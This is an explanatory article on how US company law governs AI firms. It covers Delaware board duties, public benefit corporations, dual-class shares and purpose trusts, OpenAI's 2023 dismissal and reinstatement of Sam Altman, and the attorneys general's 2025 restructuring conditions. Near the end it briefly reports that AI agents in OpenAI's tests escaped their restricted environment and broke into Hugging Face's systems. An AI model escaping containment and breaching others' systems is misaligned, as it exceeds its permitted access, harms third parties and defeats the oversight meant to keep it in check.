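# The Governance and Internal Organisation of AI Companies in Law

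## What does company law decide about a firm that builds AI?

Corporate governance is the rules about who controls a company, what they may do with it and whose interests they must serve. In AI, unlike most industries, these rules interest many people besides investors and lawyers, because a handful of companies build the most capable systems, and a few people inside each one decide what to train, how long to test it and when to release it. The main American companies are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Alphabet, which owns Google and its laboratory Google DeepMind; Meta; Microsoft; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now part of his rocket company, SpaceX. A charity controls OpenAI, a trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and the others are ordinary corporations or parts of one.

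American company law is mostly state law, and the state where a company incorporates sets the rules for its internal affairs, wherever its offices are. OpenAI and Anthropic are based in San Francisco but incorporated in Delaware, so Delaware law applies to their internal affairs. Delaware's central rule is that the board is in charge of the company. Other states differ in detail, but according to the open law casebook H2O, they all have some version of this rule.

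### Directors, officers and stockholders

Stockholders, also called shareholders, put in capital and elect the directors. The directors together form the board, which holds legal authority over the business. The board hires and fires the officers (the chief executive and other senior managers), who run the business day to day. The central rule, section 141 in the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers*, is that the board manages the company or directs those who do, unless the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding charter, provides otherwise.

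Stockholders do not run the company, though people often call them its owners. They vote on a few large matters, such as most mergers. They cannot overrule the board's other decisions, but they can replace the directors, so control of a company depends on control of its board seats. On an ordinary board, holders of a majority of the votes can remove a director with or without cause. If directors serve staggered terms, stockholders normally need cause.

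Directors depend on the officers for most of what they know. Section 141 fully protects a director who relies in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees and committees, or from outside experts whom the company chose with reasonable care. A director voting on the release of an AI model may therefore rely in good faith on the test results she is given, which the company's staff will usually have produced, summarised and selected.

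Directors owe fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act loyally and with care for the company and those it is run for. *The Delaware Way*, the state's own guide, describes loyalty as acting in good faith for the corporation and its stockholders, keeping personal interests out of decisions, never breaking the law to make money, and monitoring the company's central risks. It describes care as getting the information that matters to a decision and reading it critically. The standard for care is gross negligence, so a court will step in only when a director falls far short of reasonable care.

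Courts apply these duties through the business judgment rule, which is a presumption in the directors' favour. If a stockholder sues over a failed product launch, the court will not ask whether the launch was wise, provided that most of the directors had no conflicting interest, informed themselves and acted in good faith. The reasoning is that sensible stockholders want directors to take risks, and directors will stop taking them if they expect judges to second-guess every bad outcome. If most of the directors did have a conflict, the presumption can fall away, and they generally have to prove that the transaction was entirely fair to the company. A company's certificate of incorporation can also free directors from paying damages for carelessness, but never for disloyalty.

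### Three legal forms

In an ordinary corporation, directors have wide discretion over how to seek profit, but they must ultimately act for the benefit of the stockholders. A board can still spend heavily on safety research or turn down a lucrative contract if it can connect the choice to the company's long-run value, which a competent lawyer can nearly always help it do.

Directors have less discretion when someone offers to buy the company. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, gave the example of Musk's takeover of Twitter. He said Musk's price was so far above the valuation by Twitter's advisers that the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public square. That slightly overstates the law, because Delaware courts have let boards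 refuse generous bids that they thought too low. But an ordinary board would struggle to defend refusing a bid because it distrusted the buyer.

A **charity** has no owners, so nobody can take its surplus as profit, and its assets must stay with its stated purpose. Its directors still owe duties of loyalty and care, but to that purpose. Because a charity has no stockholders to complain, the state attorney general supervises it. The blogger jeanne-s (2026) explains that this form appeals to an AI laboratory because a nonprofit board can legally turn down money. However, a charity can only take donations, not sell investors a share of its future profits, and training large models costs more than donors tend to give.

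A **public benefit corporation**, or PBC, is a for-profit company with stockholders and a public purpose stated in its certificate of incorporation. Delaware has offered the form since August 2013, according to H2O's *Public Benefit Corporations*. Few listed companies have used it, and two that have, the eyewear seller Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade, are far smaller than OpenAI or Anthropic. The governing text is short, and three sections of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* contain the main rules. The legislature last revised the directors' duties in 2020. According to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2026 Amendments to the Delaware General Corporation Law* (2026), the latest changes to the corporation statute affect only sections 242, 275 and 312, so the PBC provisions are unchanged.

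Section 362 requires a public benefit corporation's certificate of incorporation to name at least one specific public benefit. The section defines this broadly as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative one, on people, communities or interests other than stockholders in their capacity as stockholders. Anthropic's certificate commits the company to developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for the long-term good of humanity. That purpose is so broad that someone could probably defend almost any product decision under it.

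Section 365 requires the board to balance the stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of those whom the company's conduct materially affects, and the named public benefit. It does not rank or weight these interests. A director meets her duty to the company and its stockholders if her decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". The last condition requires only that some sensible person could accept the decision, not that such a person would have made it. This is again the business judgment rule, applied to more interests.

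The same section then limits who can hold directors to the balance. Directors owe no duty to any member of the public on account of the public benefit, or to anyone whom the company's conduct affects. Anthropic's certificate mentions humanity, but that gives no member of the public a claim. Stockholders can sue over the balance if their holding is large enough. A failure to balance does not count as bad faith or disloyalty unless the director had a conflict or the certificate provides otherwise. Before 2020, a company had to write this protection into its certificate, but it now applies by default. A certificate can also excuse directors from damages for anything short of disloyalty or bad faith, so a director who balances badly but honestly will normally pay nothing.

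Section 366 requires the company to give its stockholders a statement at least every two years. The statement must include the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done. The board chooses the objectives and standards and also assesses the results. The company does not have to publish the statement or have an outsider certify it unless its certificate or bylaws require it.

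The form is also fairly easy to leave. Since 2020 the statute has required no special vote to give up PBC status, so a company can do it by an ordinary amendment of its certificate. xAI began with the equivalent status in Nevada, as a benefit corporation whose registered purpose, as the Future of Life Institute recorded it, was to advance scientific discovery and understanding of the universe. It became an ordinary corporation after about a year, according to *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* (2026), a presentation to a law conference in Hamburg.

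### Shares, votes and trusts

None of these forms determines who elects the directors of a for-profit company. The default, in the Delaware Code's *Voting rights of stockholders; proxies; limitations* (2019), is one vote per share, but a company can change this almost freely. Under section 151, in the Delaware Code's *Stock and Dividends*, it may issue several classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers. Under section 141, its certificate of incorporation may give one class the right to elect particular directors, and only that class can then remove them without cause. A company can therefore separate voting power completely from a financial stake. Anthropic, for instance, has issued special shares that carry great voting power but no claim on profits.

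The commonest use is the dual-class structure, in which some holders, usually founders, have more votes than their financial stake would carry. Founders' shares typically have ten votes each and the public's have one. If a founder owns a fraction *x* of all the shares, and everyone else holds the one-vote kind, the founder's portion of the votes is

10*x* / (1 + 9*x*)

which passes one half once *x* passes one eleventh. About 9% of the company is enough to win every vote. At Meta, by the undated figures in IoD's *What are dual-class shares?*, Mark Zuckerberg holds 13.6% of the shares and 57% of the votes. SpaceX listed in June 2026 with the same ten-to-one arrangement, and *The Governance of Dual Class Firms* (2026) puts Musk at about 42% of the claim on its cash flows and more than 80% of the votes.

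Founders are using dual-class shares more often. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a count by Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida, who found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, against about 10% over the previous four and a half decades. Large investors have opposed the structure for years but keep buying the shares. Ritter found that in the three years after listing, technology companies with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points, while those with a single class underperformed by 2.4 points. The structure itself may explain little of the difference, because the founders who can insist on extra votes are the ones whose companies investors most want to own.

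Stock exchanges relax their rules for companies under this kind of control. Nasdaq normally requires a listed company to have a board with a majority of independent directors, and independent committees for pay and nominations. It exempts a "controlled company", which Nasdaq (2009) defined as one where an individual, a group or another company holds more than half of the voting power. Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm guide, still lists controlled companies among the exceptions, and Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its share sale, describes the company as one of them. The exemption is odd because it removes a protection from outside shareholders when they cannot outvote whoever controls the company.

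Delaware law places one serious limit on controllers, which concerns self-dealing. If a controlling stockholder does business with the company, or gets a benefit from a transaction that the other stockholders do not share, section 144 offers three main ways to protect the deal from challenge: approval by a committee of disinterested directors, approval by the disinterested stockholders, or proof that the deal was fair. Taking the company private requires both approvals, or proof of fairness. The definition of control depends on votes and board seats, so a holder with no financial stake can meet it. But section 144 will seldom apply to the timing of a product launch, because that is not usually a deal of this kind.

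A trust, like a founder, can hold the decisive votes in a company. In an ordinary trust, trustees look after property for named beneficiaries, who can take them to court if they do it badly. A purpose trust has a purpose instead of beneficiaries, and the purpose need not be charitable. Because nobody then has an obvious right to complain, Delaware law provides for an "enforcer", whom the trust document names or, failing that, the Court of Chancery appoints. The Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 12 and Title 13*, in force since August 2025, treats enforcers as fiduciaries by default and allows the document to give one person the exclusive right to enforce the trust. Under the default rule, a person cannot petition the court solely on the basis of an interest shared with the general public. If a purpose trust holds the shares that elect a company's directors, the trustees can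 control the company according to their interpretation of the purpose. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, describe an arrangement of this kind that they designed for Anthropic.

### One release decision under three forms

Suppose a company has finished a model that will earn a great deal of money. Its testers have found nothing alarming so far but want three more months to check whether the model could help someone build a weapon. A rival will launch in six weeks. The directors have read the testers' report and the sales forecast, and none has a personal interest in whether the launch is delayed.

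The board of an ordinary corporation must decide in good faith for the benefit of the company and its stockholders. It may release an AI model now because it expects real revenue and considers the danger speculative, or it may wait because a disaster would bring lawsuits, regulators and damage to the company's reputation. But it may not announce that waiting will leave stockholders worse off in both the short and the long run, and then wait anyway for the good of the world. It also may not release a model when it knows that doing so breaks the law.

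A charity's board must serve the charity's purpose and can pursue money only as a means to it. The board can delay releasing a model for three months or three years, or scrap it, without a commercial reason. It can also release the model now if the directors honestly believe that people will benefit from it or that the income will pay for safer research, but it cannot do so to enrich insiders.

When deciding whether to release a model, the directors of a PBC must weigh the revenue lost by waiting, the people whom the model might harm or help, and the purpose in the certificate. They may wait and say openly that the reason is public safety, even at a cost to stockholders. They may also release the model, after a proper discussion, if they judge that the remaining risk is small and the benefits wide. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives the decision whether to deploy a particular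 AI system as an example of the latitude that the PBC form allows a board. The statute rules out decisions that are uninformed, tainted by a conflict of interest, or so extreme that nobody of sound judgment would approve them. Leaving the public's interests out of the discussion altogether would also breach the duty to balance.

So a careful board can lawfully choose caution or commercial gain under all three forms. The forms differ mostly in which reasons directors can safely record in the minutes, and those reasons matter most when the cost to investors is too large to justify as prudence. At that point a charity can accept the loss, a PBC can defend accepting it, and an ordinary corporation is in legal difficulty. Such cases are rare, and even then the form at most permits the cautious choice. *The Law of the Corporation as AI Law* states that corporate form "confers discretion without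 directing its exercise". To bind itself more tightly, a company has to act deliberately, through its certificate of incorporation or an agreement with a regulator.

That makes the choice of directors more important than the company's label. The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, owns only about 26% of OpenAI's business but appoints its board. Microsoft is the only one of the six companies whose ordinary stockholders, voting in proportion to their holdings, actually choose the directors. Musk's position may change soon, since Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reported that SpaceX was negotiating a merger with Tesla in late November 2026.

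| Company | Legal form | Ultimate controller |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Delaware PBC under a charity | The OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the board |
| Anthropic | Delaware PBC, listed | The Long-Term Benefit Trust for most board seats; the founders' company for most other votes |
| Alphabet | Ordinary corporation, listed | Its founders, through ten-vote shares |
| Meta | Ordinary corporation, listed | Mark Zuckerberg, through ten-vote shares |
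| Microsoft | Ordinary corporation, listed | No single holder; many stockholders elect the board |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed corporation | Elon Musk, through ten-vote shares |

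## What happened when OpenAI's charity board dismissed the chief executive?

On 17 November 2023 the directors of OpenAI's parent charity dismissed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Five days later they agreed to take him back, and most of them left the board. They had full legal control of the company throughout, so the episode is a good test of how much power such control gives a board in practice. Several of the people involved have since described the events under oath.

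### Investors' money under a charity's control

Musk, Altman, Greg Brockman and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a charity. Its goal was to advance digital intelligence for the benefit of humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". According to OpenAI (2024), it raised $137 million in cash donations, less than a third of it from Musk, as well as computing credits and discounts from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. By 2019 its leaders estimated they would need around $10 billion to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. They did not expect donors to give that much.

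In March 2019 the charity therefore created a for-profit subsidiary, moved its staff there and sold stakes to investors. The first round raised over $100 million, and Microsoft then invested $1 billion. Investors and employees could make money from the subsidiary only up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Everything above the limit belonged to the charity. OpenAI (2019) called this a "capped-profit" company.

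If someone invests an amount *I* under a cap of *m* times, and the stake earns *R* in total, then

investor's share = min(*R*, *mI*)

charity's share = max(0, *R* − *mI*)

So $10 million invested in the first round could return at most $1 billion, the example TechCrunch gave at the time. If the stake earned $1.5 billion, the charity would get the $500 million above the cap, but it would get nothing if the stake earned $900 million. The first-round investors together could take more than $10 billion before they reached their limit. Very few investments return 100 times the money, and below that level an investor under the cap has the same financial incentives as any other investor. Later investors had different caps. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft was not part of the first round, and according to a forum comment, *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, Altman said in 2021 that the cap was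 by then in "single digits".

The cap limited what investors could earn, and other rules kept them from running the company. The Harvard legal scholars Fried and Reiter (2026) write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that the charity's board controlled the subsidiary and that only its directors could elect or remove one another. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. All investors and employees signed agreements accepting that OpenAI's charter came first, even if they lost their whole stake. In the paperwork, OpenAI advised investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".

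By 2023 Microsoft held 49% of the subsidiary, on Fried and Reiter's figures, and had committed up to $13 billion, but it had no seat on the board. Fried and Reiter conclude that no legal duty barred the directors from harming investors for the sake of the mission.

### Five days in November 2023

The board had eight members in March 2019 and six by November 2023. Three of the six worked at OpenAI: Altman; Brockman, who chaired the board; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, a researcher at Georgetown University. Four votes made a majority, so the three outsiders needed one insider's vote, and Sutskever joined them.

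At noon on Friday 17 November, the four told Altman by video call that they were removing him as chief executive and as a director. They also removed Brockman as chair of the board, and he resigned from the company. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. In the announcement, OpenAI (2023) said that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work. The announcement gave no examples. Microsoft heard the news only minutes before the public did.

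Over the weekend Microsoft and other investors, led by the venture firm Thrive Capital, pressed the board to bring Altman back, as did OpenAI's own executives. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told the directors that they could not have a duty to let the company die. One of them replied that the destruction of the company could be consistent with the board's mission. That was defensible in charity law, because the directors owed their duties to the charity's purpose and not to the business, but it badly hurt the board's standing with employees, who cited the remark against it in their letter. The directors also discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. Sutskever later confirmed this in testimony covered by Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026).

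Murati spent her two days in charge trying to get Altman reinstated. On Sunday the board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft responded by offering to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else from OpenAI who wanted to join them in a new research subsidiary.

In a letter that came out on Monday, employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless every director resigned and the board appointed two new independent directors and reinstated Altman and Brockman. Microsoft had assured them that it had jobs for everyone, according to the letter, reproduced in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*. More than 500 people had signed when the first reports appeared, and 747 of 770 employees (97%) had signed by the end of the day, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023).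 The signatories included Murati and Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal three days earlier and now publicly regretted it.

Shear, the board's new chief executive, threatened to resign unless the directors showed him evidence of wrongdoing, according to a newsletter article, *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*.

The board gave way on Wednesday 22 November, and Altman returned as chief executive. He rejoined the board in March 2024. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the new members were Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Taylor (2023), the new chair, wrote that he intended to step away once the transition was complete. He was still chair when he testified in May 2026, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026).

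### What the directors later said under oath

According to KTVU's *Live updates*, the testimony came from Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's shift toward profit, which the court dismissed. Toner said that no single incident had led to Altman's dismissal. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) quoted her as describing "a pattern of behavior" that concerned Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She also gave an example that was not public in 2023, testifying that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (Daily Journal).

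McCauley said she had thought the structure could resist pressure from investors, but that it depended on the company's leaders keeping the charity's board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Directors who no longer believe the chief executive can hardly claim the legal protection for relying on his reports in good faith.

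Sutskever testified that he had considered removing Altman for at least a year. At the request of other directors, he had written a 52-page document alleging a "consistent pattern of lying" and saying that Altman set executives against one another. Murati, who was not a director, similarly testified that Altman would tell one person one thing and another the opposite, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026). Altman denied it all, telling the court that he had not been trying to deceive the board and felt bad about "the misunderstandings", as the California Insider reported.

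Toner and McCauley lost their seats over the decision and have an interest in defending it. Sutskever now runs a competitor, but he still owned a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion when he testified, so he had little to gain financially from damaging its chief executive. However, much of his evidence was second-hand. He has acknowledged under oath that he took many of the claims from Murati and did not check them with the other people concerned.

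### Why the decision did not hold

The directors' legal position was strong to the end. Investors could not vote them out, and the letter signed by 747 employees had no legal force. Some venture investors were exploring a lawsuit, but they had signed documents accepting that the company's mission might lead to the loss of their whole investment. Altman could come back only because the directors who had dismissed him agreed.

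The board could not make OpenAI's employees stay. Employees can resign, and California law voids most agreements that stop people from joining a competitor. OpenAI's value lay largely in a few hundred people who knew how to build its models, and rivals were already trying to recruit them. The board could not replace a whole research staff as quickly as it could replace a chief executive.

The employees also held equity. Companies usually grant it over several years, and anyone who leaves early forfeits the unvested part, which is normally a reason to stay. But equity in a collapsing company is worth little, vested or not, so once most of their colleagues were threatening to leave, employees could best protect their shares by getting Altman back. OpenAI had introduced equity in 2019 to attract staff, which gave them a financial interest in the company's commercial success.

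Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable. People who walk out usually give up a salary, a team and access to equipment, but Microsoft had the money and computing power to replace all of these, and Altman would be there too. It did not need a vote on OpenAI's board to have this influence. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said Microsoft would benefit whether Altman worked at OpenAI or at Microsoft. The directors had no comparable offer to make. Nobody knows how many of the 747 employees would have moved, because the board gave in before anyone had to.

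The directors accused Altman of a lack of candour but did not openly explain why. According to Fortune (2023), the staff letter complained that the directors had given no evidence for their allegations. They could have told the story about ChatGPT's launch in one sentence, and it would have given employees something concrete to judge. Still, a fuller account might not have saved the decision. Sutskever had written the case against Altman, and Murati had discussed removing him with Sutskever "for a long time", yet both signed the letter calling for his return.

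### Who or what was at fault?

Many people blame the directors. They gave OpenAI's largest investor almost no notice, chose an interim chief executive who promptly worked against them, and had to find another within two days. Sutskever has said under oath that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. If inexperience fully explains what happened, the structure was sound and a more capable board could have made it work. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* defends that structure because it gave the charity a legally enforceable duty to put the public before investors. But better preparation would not have removed the staff's equity or Microsoft's offer, so a more capable board might also have lost, though more slowly.

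A 2025 chapter in the Harvard Law Review, *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, argues that the structure was the problem. OpenAI had protected its board from shareholders, but the pressure came from "superstakeholders", the chapter's term for essential employees and suppliers who also hold a stake in the profits. Fried and Reiter also blame the structure, but because it gave great power to directors who answered to nobody. They point out that the directors got the opposite of what they apparently wanted, since Altman stayed while Sutskever and Murati eventually left to start competitors. OpenAI also dissolved two of its safety teams in 2024. It is hard to know how much of this followed from the dismissal, since OpenAI was already becoming more commercial. One episode also cannot prove that the structure was bound to fail, particularly when the board never found out whether the staff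 would carry out their threat.

The directors' defenders think that they did what a charity's board is meant to do. One former director, quoted in the Harvard chapter, said the aim was to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission". David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a charity's board may properly dismiss a chief executive who is not advancing the mission, and that it should not accept incomplete or unreliable information from him. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, but this part of his evidence is ordinary charity law. The talks with Anthropic also had a precedent in OpenAI's own policy, because in 2019 it had said that it was willing to merge with an organisation that shared its values, even if investors got nothing.

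The testimony supports the directors' account of why they acted, because a board cannot supervise a company if it does not trust what the chief executive tells it. It is harder to establish that money defeated them. Equity and Microsoft's offer made the revolt possible, but some who joined it gave other reasons. Sutskever said he signed to keep the company from being destroyed. According to a trial report carried by Sarkariforms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety.

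## What did the state attorneys general change in OpenAI's 2025 restructuring?

In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to end the charity's control of the business. A new public benefit corporation would run OpenAI, while the charity would hire its own staff and fund projects in areas such as health care, education and science. In practice, OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California not to object. When they agreed in October 2025, the charity kept its power to appoint the company's board, and OpenAI accepted about twenty conditions.

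### Why two states had a say

State attorneys general make sure that charities use their assets for their stated purposes, and those of Delaware and California both oversaw OpenAI's charity. Its founders incorporated it in Delaware in December 2015, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) identifies OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". The charity also operated in California and registered there in 2017. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) relies on a state law that lets California's attorney general supervise out-of-state charities if they do business or hold assets in California.

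The charity's most important asset was arguably its control of the company. Not For Private Gain, a campaign by lawyers, advocates and former OpenAI employees, argued in April 2025 that giving up this control would violate the charity's purpose. If that is right, the December plan would have been unlawful however much investors paid.

### How the plan changed

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened her review on 9 October 2024, after news of the plan had leaked but before OpenAI announced it. She hired outside lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, ran his own investigation that lasted about a year and a half, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025).

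On 5 May 2025, after pressure from both offices, OpenAI announced that the charity would keep control of the new corporation. In a letter a week later, Not For Private Gain objected that control of a board is different from a duty to the mission. The old subsidiary's operating agreement put the mission before everything else, but directors of a public benefit corporation normally only have to balance it against stockholders' financial interests, even if a charity appointed every director. The remedy was to write a stricter duty into the new company's certificate of incorporation.

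OpenAI (2025) told Bonta in a letter on 15 May that a full understanding of the facts would show it had complied with the law and would defeat many of the critics' legal arguments. However, the final certificate does contain a stricter duty for decisions about safety and security only.

Bonta's office and OpenAI signed the memorandum on 27 October 2025. Jennings issued her statement of no objection the next day, and OpenAI completed the restructuring. The charity became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* called the result "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry".

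### Money and votes

The restructuring removed the profit caps, and all owners of OpenAI Group now hold ordinary stock. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% at closing, worth about $130 billion, and Microsoft held roughly 27%. Current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

The charity had held about 2%, according to a 2023 press estimate, plus the right to everything above the caps. It gave up a claim that would have paid off mainly if OpenAI became extremely profitable, and received a much larger share of more ordinary success. It also received a warrant, which gives it the right to more shares if OpenAI Group's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years.

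Outsiders cannot tell whether this exchange was fair, because OpenAI has not published the full terms of the caps or the warrant. Bonta did not vouch for its fairness either; the memorandum lists the deal's financial fairness among the things he relied on when he agreed not to object.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) warns that the warrant could lead the Foundation to favour speed over caution, even when its safety committee is deciding whether to release a model. That is possible, but OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price at the end of the 15 years. A director who cared only about the warrant would have little reason to rush a particular model's release and would also want to avoid a disaster.

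The Foundation controls OpenAI Group through a special class of shares, Class N, rather than through its 26% financial stake. Only Class N shares carry the power to appoint the company's directors, and the Foundation's board can also remove those directors by its own vote. Aguilar and Bracy (2026) point out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still control the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups that has campaigned against the restructuring.

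Other stockholders do have one power over the board. The certificate allows a two-thirds vote of stockholders to remove directors, although the other holders cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If the Foundation has a fraction *f* of these votes and opposes the removal, the fraction of all the other votes needed to succeed is

(2/3) / (1 − *f*)

With the Foundation's stake *f* at 26%, removing a director would take about 90% of the other votes. If the stake fell to 10%, it would take 74%. Investors could then remove a director they disliked, but the Foundation would still choose the replacement. Still, the threat of removal could make a director give more weight to investors' interests, and that threat will grow if the Foundation sells shares or OpenAI issues many new ones.

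### The conditions

**Safety and the mission.** OpenAI Group has the same mission as the Foundation, to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. On safety and security issues, its directors must consider only that mission, not stockholders' financial interests. This goes well beyond the ordinary duty to balance the two. If OpenAI's testers wanted three more months to test a model while a rival prepared to launch, the directors would have to ignore what the delay cost stockholders.

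This rule has two weaknesses. First, "safety and security" has no public definition. It covers everything the Foundation's safety committee decides, and presumably whether to release a dangerous model, but a decision about lobbying against a safety law is harder to classify. Second, directors may sincerely believe that the mission needs revenue. A board that thinks humanity will be better off if OpenAI builds the most advanced systems first can treat a commercial setback as a setback for humanity, without mentioning stockholders.

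The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company, and can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow the release. A contract between the Foundation and the company must give the committee an effective right of approval over the company's safety decisions. The Foundation must notify California's attorney general before it materially changes the committee's authority.

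**Directors.** The committee's chair may not be a director of OpenAI Group, but can attend all its board meetings and receives everything its directors regularly receive. Zico Kolter, a computer scientist, was chair at closing. Within a year of closing, at least one other director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board. Most of OpenAI Group's directors must be independent, meaning they are not employees or managers and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. OpenAI Group's board itself decides who meets that test. Directors who serve on both boards must take yearly training on their duties to each, and the company's own chief compliance officer gives part of it.

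The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a change in the company's mission, a cut in the rights of OpenAI's Class N shares, or moving either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal at the Foundation's expense. The memorandum doesn't let him veto it, but he can use the notice period to go to court. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, also secured advance notice of significant governance changes. Many of the protections last only as long as the Foundation holds its Class N shares, which its board can decide to give up. Giving them up would almost certainly count as a change of control and so require notice.

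**Resources and reporting.** OpenAI Group must give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides what is reasonable if the two disagree. The company must also publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, which the Delaware statute does not require of public benefit corporations. Its senior staff must be available to meet the California attorney general's office every quarter, and members of a Foundation committee must be available twice a year. OpenAI also promised to keep reducing the risks its products pose to teenagers.

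**The Charter.** OpenAI must publish its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, and use it to carry out the mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project with similar values that comes close to building AGI first. Jennings's office regarded the Charter as an important concession. But OpenAI Group's certificate does not include the promise, and Not For Private Gain's lawyers think the promise cannot bind the company unless it is added there.

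### Who can enforce them

The memorandum is a contract between California's attorney general and the charity, the OpenAI Foundation. Both accept that the Superior Court in San Francisco will settle disputes, and neither can end the agreement without the other's consent. It sets no penalty for a breach. Many of its promises concern OpenAI Group, which is not a party, so California would probably have to press the Foundation to use its control over the company. In Delaware, Jennings can act on behalf of the Foundation's beneficiaries.

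| Condition | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|
| The Foundation appoints OpenAI Group's directors | The Foundation, through its Class N shares; both attorneys general |
| Only the mission counts on safety and security | The Foundation, by replacing directors; both attorneys general, by acting against the Foundation if it fails to |
| The safety committee can halt a release | The Foundation, under its contract with the company; both attorneys general |
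| Two directors serve only on the Foundation's board | Both attorneys general |
| Advance notice of major changes | Both attorneys general |
| Public reports and an independent majority | Both attorneys general |
| Headquarters stay in California | California's attorney general |
| The Charter's promise to help a rival | Doubtful |

Members of the public do not appear in the table because the memorandum gives rights only to the two parties. Large stockholders could perhaps sue over the safety rule, since it is in the company's certificate, but few investors would sue to enforce a rule that disregards their financial interests. So if the Foundation's directors are unwilling to act against the company, enforcement depends on the two elected attorneys general and on how much they can find out.

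### The first year

The best public evidence that the safety committee uses its powers is Kolter's testimony in Musk's lawsuit in May 2026. He said that the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed, that it had caused other delays by requesting more information, and that the company had not resisted. OpenAI has not disclosed which models were delayed or what the delays cost.

In July 2026 OpenAI added two financial executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. On 21 July it disclosed that AI agents in its tests had escaped their restricted environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), about 700 agents took part, and OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. OpenAI said that the safety committee would oversee its investigation. Nobody has said publicly whether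 the committee knew about the warning signs, which began in May.

On 9 September 2026 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board but not the company's. The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy document by opponents of the restructuring, counts him as the required second separate director. It criticises OpenAI for acting "at the last minute", although the deadline was still seven weeks away.

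The appointment clearly fits Delaware's condition, which called for two directors who do not serve on the company's board. California's slightly different wording called for "at least one current NFP director" to serve only on the charity's board ("NFP" is the memorandum's term for the charity). OpenAI had said that a second director would "transition" to that role, which suggests that an existing director would leave the company's board. None did, so nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards.

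The report card concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent". It also accuses OpenAI of removing safety from its mission, whereas Not For Private Gain found the mission unchanged. Both claims may be true, because the memorandum protects the wording in the charity's certificate of incorporation, and OpenAI could drop a reference to safety from a mission statement elsewhere without changing the certificate.

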